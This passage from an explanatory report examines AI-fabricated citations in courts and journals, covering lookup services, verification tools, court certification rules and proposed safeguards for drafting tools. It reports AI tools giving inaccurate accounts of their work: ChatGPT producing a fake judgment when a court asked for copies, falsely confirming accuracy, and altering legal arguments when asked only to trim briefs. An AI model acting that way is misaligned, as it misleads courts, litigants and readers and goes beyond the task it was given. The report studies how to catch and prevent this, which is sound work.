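In a smaller sample of 300 ICLR submissions, GPTZero (2026) flagged 90 papers and confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 50. That success rate is much higher than one might expect from the formula, partly because GPTZero counted papers rather than individual references. A flag on a paper was correct if the paper contained one confirmed fabrication, even if the tool also flagged several real references in it.

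### Looking up court cases

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free lookup service for US case citations. It announced the service in *Citation Lookup API* (2024) as a guardrail for people who use AI to write legal text. The database now contains about 18.1 million citations, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

A user can submit about 50 pages of text at a time. The software finds everything that looks like a case citation and looks up the volume, the series of law reports and the page. It then reports one of several results:

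- It found a matching case.
- It recognised the series but found no case at that place.
- It did not recognise the series, as with "33 Umbrella 422".
- It found more than one match. "1 H. 150", for instance, could refer to a case in either *Handy's Ohio Reports* or the *Hawaii Reports*.

A match means only that the database has a case at that volume and page of the law reports, so the user or another program must still compare the names. The invented case "Varghese" in *Mata* had the volume and page number of a real case with a different name, so a lookup by number alone could have returned a match.

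A failed lookup does not prove fabrication either. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial of a commercial tool that uses CourtListener. The tool caught the reviewer's made-up citations, but it gave the same warning for real cases that had only a Westlaw number and rejected others because the brief had abbreviated their names. The lookup service also does not cover statutes or law journals.

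This is a particular problem for people without a lawyer, who often cannot afford Westlaw or Lexis. Liu and colleagues contrast the United States with Canada, where the free database CanLII covers courts across the country. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

### Citing by identifier only

A drafting tool can avoid most fabricated references if the language model never writes them. Tay describes how some academic search tools do this:

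1. The database gives every passage a unique identifier, which stays attached when the tool retrieves the passage.
2. The model writes its answer and marks each source with the identifier alone. For example, it might write that Singapore's oldest public branch library is in Queenstown, followed by the code of the passage that says so.
3. Ordinary software checks that each code belongs to a passage the tool retrieved.
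4. The software replaces the code with the title, authors and other details stored in the database.

The model can still make up a code, but the third step catches it unless the code matches another retrieved passage. This method is much more reliable than asking the model to be careful. It works best with a fixed collection of documents, and Tay notes that general chatbots searching the open web cannot easily adopt it.

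The model can still attach a genuine code to a claim that the passage does not support. If the database has a wrong publication year, the software will copy it. The retrieved paper could also have been retracted, or could itself be AI-written and contain invented references.

The safeguard also ends when the text leaves the tool, since a chatbot that later tidies the reference list can still corrupt it.

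### Can AI test whether a source supports a claim?

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the right document. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a program that first checks whether a scientific reference exists, then searches several open-access services for the full text. Because a search can return the wrong paper, the program compares the title on the first page with the reference before it assesses the claim. If the paper is behind a paywall, the program may not have the full text unless the user supplies a copy.

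*CiteAnchor* (2026) addresses a related task: identifying the real work behind a faulty reference. This could help authors correct garbled details. But it uses the reference without the surrounding text, so someone must still check whether the recovered work supports the claim.

Liu and colleagues tested support checks on legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 AI-written descriptions of what courts had decided. The best system was an agent built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases, read opinions and search the web. The team's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives its results by type of error:

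| Error | Share the agent caught |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% |
| Name of one case with the citation of another | 97.1% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

Page numbers were hard to check because free databases often lack the official page breaks. The results for quotations and content are impressive, since many of the altered quotations differed from the original by only a word or two. The agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 of the law reports instead of volume 276.

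But only 47.6% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an inserted error or a wrong description. Errors were far more common in the test than they should be in most filings, so an even smaller share of flags would probably be correct in practice. The figure for misrepresented content may also overstate performance, because 258 of the 300 AI-written descriptions were wrong, and a checker that rejected all 300 would have caught every error.

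Long briefs would be harder still. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 36.7% of the excerpts, even though they typically contained two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. For now, an AI support check seems most useful for choosing which citations a person should read first. A lawyer should still open every case that matters to the argument, including those the tool accepts.

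Checking whether a source is still valid requires information beyond its text, because an overruled opinion usually stays online unchanged. Westlaw and Lexis sell services that mark cases later courts have overruled or criticised. CourtListener shows which opinions cite a case, but the reader has to open them to find out whether they overrule or criticise it. Free Law Project has been working on an AI tool to detect when one opinion overrules another.

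For scientific papers, Naddaf and Quill mention bibCheck, a tool Cabanac helped develop for researchers at the French research agency CNRS. It checks whether a reference matches an existing work and whether that work has been retracted. Authors should repeat this check just before publication, because a journal may have retracted a cited paper since they first read it.

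## What should drafting tools and institutions be required to do?

A court, ministry or journal can make writers responsible for checking their sources, or it can check the sources itself. Florida's courts rely on the writer. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) changed the state's court rules from 15 June 2026. Any lawyer or self-represented person who signs a filing now vouches that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If the statement is untrue, the judge can hear the signer's explanation and then impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

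Under an older part of the rule, signers vouch only that, to the best of their knowledge, a document has good grounds. The new clause has no such limit, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a colleague's research would apparently still be in breach. It is less clear whether the clause covers misattributed sources, because a lawyer might argue that a citation with the right name, volume and page is accurate even if the case has nothing to do with the point it is cited for.

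Lawyers who sign the UK Upper Tribunal's claim form for judicial review in immigration cases must now confirm that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point of law (*UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026). If an authority turns out to be false, the tribunal will ordinarily refer the lawyer to a regulator. The tribunal changed the form after a "considerable increase" in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025. A widely reported High Court judgment had warned lawyers about them that June, so publicity alone was not enough to prevent them.

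Other courts ask whether the filer used AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, collects several examples in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). A trial judge in Georgia also asks this in Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026).

| Court or judge | Disclosure of AI use | What the filer confirms about authorities |
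|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | Not required | They exist and are accurately cited |
| UK Upper Tribunal, judicial review form | Not part of the new statement | They exist, can be found and support the point |
| Northern District of Texas | On the first page of a brief | General duties only |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | The tool, how the filer used it and which passages it produced | If AI was used, every citation is accurate |
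| Judge Ellerbe, Fulton County | The tool | If AI was used, every citation exists and supports the point, under penalty of perjury |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales, written submissions | Through the confirmation in the next column | If AI was used, citations exist, are accurate and are relevant |

Florida moved in the opposite direction. Several local courts had required filers to disclose AI use. The state's highest court called their orders reasonable but replaced them with the single statewide rule and barred local courts from imposing their own.

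The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) requires filers who use AI to have confirmed that the authorities they cite exist and support the point. They must disclose AI use only in some circumstances, such as when a witness relied on an AI summary or when the court asks, but they must always be ready to tell the court which tool they used, how and for what purpose. The note also warns that a tool may confirm that information is accurate "even when it is not", so asking a chatbot to check its own output is not enough.

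Connecticut requires anyone who creates or edits a filing with AI to verify the citations "produced by generative AI", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026). A lawyer who chose the cases without AI and then used it to shorten the brief might think the rule did not apply, but skipping verification would be risky. *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* (Read, 2026) reports that lawyers blamed ChatGPT for altering legal arguments in two briefs when they had asked it to cut repetition, meet word limits and format the text. Ireland's High Court avoids this ambiguity by requiring parties to independently verify all the authorities and quotations in their submissions, under a direction in force since September 2026, according to Browne Jacobson's *Irish High Court issues Practice Direction on use of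 GenAI*.

India is still working out its rules. In July 2026, its Supreme Court set aside the Essel insolvency rulings and told the Bar Council of India to form a committee on lawyers' use of fake precedents (*SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, IANS, 2026). The court had separately circulated draft AI regulations, and an association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution about using AI in the judicial system (*SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns*, LiveLaw, 2026).

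Scholarly publishers and conferences, including IOP Publishing, ICLR and ACL, more often check submissions themselves.

Governments can require consultants, by contract, to disclose their use of AI. Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid Deloitte for a health staffing plan that contained false citations, has such a clause. Deloitte later said it had used AI to support a small number of the plan's citations. If Deloitte had disclosed this when it delivered the plan, officials would have known to check the citations first.

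### Disclose, certify, attach or check?

These rules impose two kinds of duty on writers, to disclose AI use and to certify that someone checked the sources. A third would require writers to attach or link each source. A fourth requires the court, ministry or publisher to run its own check before relying on the text.

Disclosing AI use takes little effort, but it gives readers little information once most writers use AI. In the survey mentioned earlier, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they did. A judge who gave extra scrutiny to every brief with an AI notice would soon be scrutinising nearly all of them. The Civil Justice Council also expects that lawyers' use of AI will become hard to detect, because ordinary legal software increasingly includes it. Its working group could not agree on whether AI research tools should concern the courts at all. It proposes no new rule for legal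 arguments as long as the document names the lawyer responsible. It would reserve compulsory declarations for evidence, where a tool might change a witness's words.

Some people cannot disclose AI use because they do not know about it. Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser, cited a nonexistent decision called *Horleston* in a case before the Upper Tribunal. He told the tribunal "unequivocally" that he had not used an AI language model to draft the document. After checking his browsing history, his best guess was that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search without noticing. The judges tried Google's AI themselves and got several different panels of judges for the same nonexistent case. A disclosure rule would not have helped, because Mohammed would have answered no in good faith. The tribunal plans to add its new statement about authorities to other forms. If the paperwork for his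 appeal had included that statement, he would have had to vouch for *Horleston* wherever it came from.

Certification works only if the signer does the checking. Its main strength is that it names one person, which might have prevented the confusion in *Lacey*, where two firms each assumed the other had checked the cases. The Upper Tribunal says a supervisor who lets through a junior colleague's false citation is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses their own. That should discourage senior lawyers from signing work they have not checked.

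Requiring writers to attach their sources means someone has to find them. A British tax tribunal imposed this requirement in *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* after AI-produced case summaries turned out to be inaccurate. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom*, the appellant's next written argument had to quote directly from the judgments and attach them in full. An invented case has no real judgment to attach, but a chatbot can write a fake one, as ChatGPT did when the court in *Mata* asked for copies. Courts should therefore ask for a link to each judgment in an official or well-known database, or a copy from one. Journals could ask authors for a link and, if the article is behind a paywall, a private copy of the page that supports the claim.

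Of the four checks, only the receiving body's own does not depend on the writer, and only it can catch false cases introduced by a judge's staff. The bank in the Essel case blamed the Mumbai tribunal's own research for the false authorities, according to RawLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside NCLT and NCLAT Orders*. If the bank is right, no duty on its lawyers could have kept those authorities out of the decision.

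### Three cases, four duties

The table compares the effect each duty would probably have had in three cases described earlier: the order denying Hannah Payne a new trial, South Africa's draft AI policy, and the dental article that credited Guillaume Cabanac with a paper he did not write.

| Duty | *Payne* order | South African draft | Dental article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Might have alerted the judge at review | Might have alerted the minister's office at review | Unlikely to have stopped it |
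| Certify the sources | Doubtful | Might have stopped it at sign-off | Might have stopped it at sign-off |
| Attach or link the sources | Would have stopped the invented cases during drafting | Would have stopped it during drafting | Would have stopped it during drafting |
| Check by the receiving body | Would have stopped the invented cases before adoption | Would have stopped it before adoption | Would probably have stopped it at review |

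Two facts cast doubt on whether a certificate would have stopped the false citations in *Payne*. The Supreme Court of Georgia already required lawyers to check filings carefully "for truthfulness and accuracy", and the prosecutor still filed a brief there with false citations. When the justices ordered her to account for them, she missed one. A lawyer who checks poorly under a direct order may not check better when signing a standard certificate.

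If the prosecutor had needed to attach every case, she would have discovered, before sending the judge anything, that some did not exist. She could easily have attached the misattributed cases, so the judge's office would still have had to read them. A Fulton County judge had already issued a rule on proposed orders in July 2025, two months before the *Payne* order (*Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025)). But it governed only that judge's cases, and Payne's was in another county.

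In South Africa, disclosing the use of AI would at least have given the minister's office a reason to look at the reference list. But the office was reading the draft for its proposals and might have accepted an assurance that officials had used AI only for editing. A copy of each source would have been harder to fake than that assurance. An official who spent ten minutes on each of the list's 39 entries, not counting public submissions, would have finished in six and a half hours, whereas the revised draft is now expected almost a year late.

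The dental article was about ChatGPT, so a general statement that ChatGPT had been used would have surprised nobody. A required link to each cited source would have worked better, because *Nature* had no such article. The journal's software could also have searched for the title, but a lenient program might have accepted Cabanac's similarly titled preprint as a match. A program that also compared journal names would have flagged the citation.

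On this evidence, requiring writers to supply the source is a better first defence than requiring disclosure or a signature. The receiving body should then check any document before adopting it, especially a proposed order.

### Requirements for drafting tools

A drafting tool can do some of this work before anyone signs. The first requirement should be that it cite only documents it has retrieved. The academic search tools that Tay describes already do this by letting the model supply only an identifier. General chatbots cannot adopt this method as easily, but they could be built to format something as a reference only if they have opened a page for it.

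If the tool finds nothing, it should leave a gap and report "not found". It must use a separate message, "not checked", when a database did not respond or does not cover that kind of source. İlter's second audit program and CourtListener's lookup service already make similar distinctions. A writer who sees "not found" beside a sentence may drop the claim, but will probably keep it if the tool offers the nearest plausible title instead.

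When a writer insists on a reference that the tool cannot confirm, such as an old book, the tool should mark it as unchecked in the visible text. Comments and hidden data often disappear when someone copies the text or saves it as a PDF. If the emailed outline in *Lacey* had included the words "not checked" after each case, the associate would not have assumed that someone had checked them.

Marks can survive until publication. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* notes that dozens of footnotes in the "Make America Healthy Again" report still contained a label left by OpenAI's citation system. The label helped journalists after publication, but it didn't help the officials who cleared the report, because it was a string of code that meant nothing to most readers. Marks need to be in plain words to be useful to the people checking a document.

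Once a person has verified a reference, the tool should not change it. The tool could replace the reference with a code before the model rewrites the text and restore the original afterwards, so that the model cannot alter it. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment offers some support for this approach, since models damaged fewer correct fields when they revised entries in a separate step.

A locked reference can still become a misattribution if the model changes the sentence in front of it. Suppose a writer has confirmed that a study found a drug "may reduce" pain in adults, and the model shortens this to "reduces pain". The writer has not checked the new claim, so the tool should keep the reference but reset its status to "support not checked". This would also have helped the Connecticut lawyers, whose arguments changed as they trimmed their briefs.

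Finally, the tool should store a provenance record for each citation, showing which search or person supplied the source, which document was retrieved, who opened it and when, and any later changes to the sentence citing it. With this record, Mohammed could have found out how *Horleston* got into his document, and South Africa's investigators would not have had to ask whether their false references came from Chile.

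Some lawyers already keep such records by hand. Clayton Utz's *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* advises litigators in Australia to save the name of the tool, the prompts and the outputs in case a court asks. A built-in record would need only the history of each citation, not the whole conversation, which may include confidential client information. The record should also stay attached to the document, because a colleague elsewhere who has to sign it can't use a record kept in one firm's account.

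Existing products therefore show that the first two requirements are practical. The lasting mark, the locked reference and the portable record go further than those products do. They build on experiments and on advice written for people, and someone would need to test whether writers heed the marks or delete them.

### Are existing duties enough?

Many lawyers think new rules are unnecessary. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had reviewed its output. According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026), lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024. Jonathan Tropp, a lawyer in Connecticut, called it "ironic" that courts think they need a rule for something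 already within their power (Day Pitney's *Conn.'s Proposed AI Rule Not A Shock To Attys*).

Courts already had the power to punish lawyers who file false citations, and nobody has shown that a new rule reduces them. But existing duties leave some gaps. People who represent themselves are not bound by a professional code, and the rules in Florida and in Australia's Federal Court explicitly cover them. In *Fivehouse*, the judge chose not to rely on the federal rule about legal arguments. A rule like Florida's would have applied directly to at least one of the prosecutor's errors, a citation to a page that does not exist.

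A new form may also help simply because filers see the question at the right moment. The Upper Tribunal could test this by comparing the share of claims with false authorities before and after it changed the form. It would have to look up every citation in a random sample of claims from both periods, because judges may have become better at noticing false ones.

### Who would bear the cost?

Strict rules may hurt people who have nobody to help them. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales, quoted by the Civil Justice Council, acknowledges that a chatbot may be a litigant's only source of advice and that litigants rarely have the skills to check that advice. The council worries that regulation could discourage the use of a tool that improves access to justice. It suggests that a declaration of AI use might at least alert the judge, but leaves the question open because its working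 group was considering only lawyers.

Dismissing someone's case over a citation they could not check seems too harsh for a first mistake. When a litigant files electronically, the court could instead look up the cited cases, list any it cannot find, and give the litigant a few days to withdraw or explain them. That would also save the opponent from researching them. The court could not treat a failed lookup as proof that a case is fabricated, since free databases are incomplete.

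India's lower courts particularly need compulsory checks before filing. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* argues for them because district courts give the final decision in more than 85% of litigation and have no systematic way to detect fabricated case citations. Appeals will therefore not correct most of their mistakes.

Small journals have a similar problem. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a year with 40 references each. The best checker in the tests described earlier wrongly flagged 3.7% of real references. At that rate, the journal would get about 150 false alarms a year, which would take 12 hours to check at five minutes each. At 28%, the lowest rate among the five tools in another test, it would get more than 1,100, which would take about 93 hours. A volunteer editor might manage 12 hours but not 93. If authors had to supply a working link for each reference, the journal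 would need to check by hand only the references without one and a sample of the rest.

### What about honest authors?

Automatic checks will flag many real sources, and an author may lose a publication or a reputation because a database is incomplete. The risk is higher for authors who cite work in languages other than English. ICLR's system could flag a real paper because someone had translated its title into English, and the articles about which *Nature*'s journalists could not reach a conclusion often cited regional journals in other languages. A journal that rejected papers automatically would discourage authors from citing such work.

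The journal should therefore ask the author about a flagged citation before acting on it. An author who has read the source can usually answer with a link, a library record or a photograph of the first page. The journal should reject or correct the paper only if the author cannot show that the source exists, and a person should make that decision. This takes time, which is hard for conferences with thousands of submissions and fixed dates. They could ask for missing links when authors submit, which would settle most questions before review starts.

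### Will certification become a formality?

People sign standard statements without thinking about them, and a severe warning may not change that. Judge Ellerbe's certificate is signed under penalty of perjury, and her order rules out mistake, lack of technical skill and shortage of time as excuses. But the Michigan lawyer in *Barber* used AI to prepare the notice announcing his new "verification protocols", and the notice contained more false attributions. He would probably have signed a certificate too.

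A more specific certificate would be harder to sign without checking the sources. For each citation, it could name the person who opened the source and give the page that supports the point. A false entry would then be a false statement about a particular act, and the signer could not easily blame a colleague or the tool.

Courts could back this up with spot checks. The *Lacey* brief had 27 citations, of which about nine were wrong in some way and at least two were to cases that did not exist. If a clerk had picked five at random and only looked up whether the cases existed, the chance of finding one of the two invented cases would have been

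1 − C(25, 5) / C(27, 5) ≈ 34%

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five citations from *n*. If the clerk had also read the cited passages, and so could recognise any of the nine errors, the chance would have been

1 − C(18, 5) / C(27, 5) ≈ 89%

A clerk needs perhaps an hour to read five passages, so a court could not do this for every brief. It could do it for a few randomly chosen briefs each week and for every proposed order, and tell lawyers in advance that it does.
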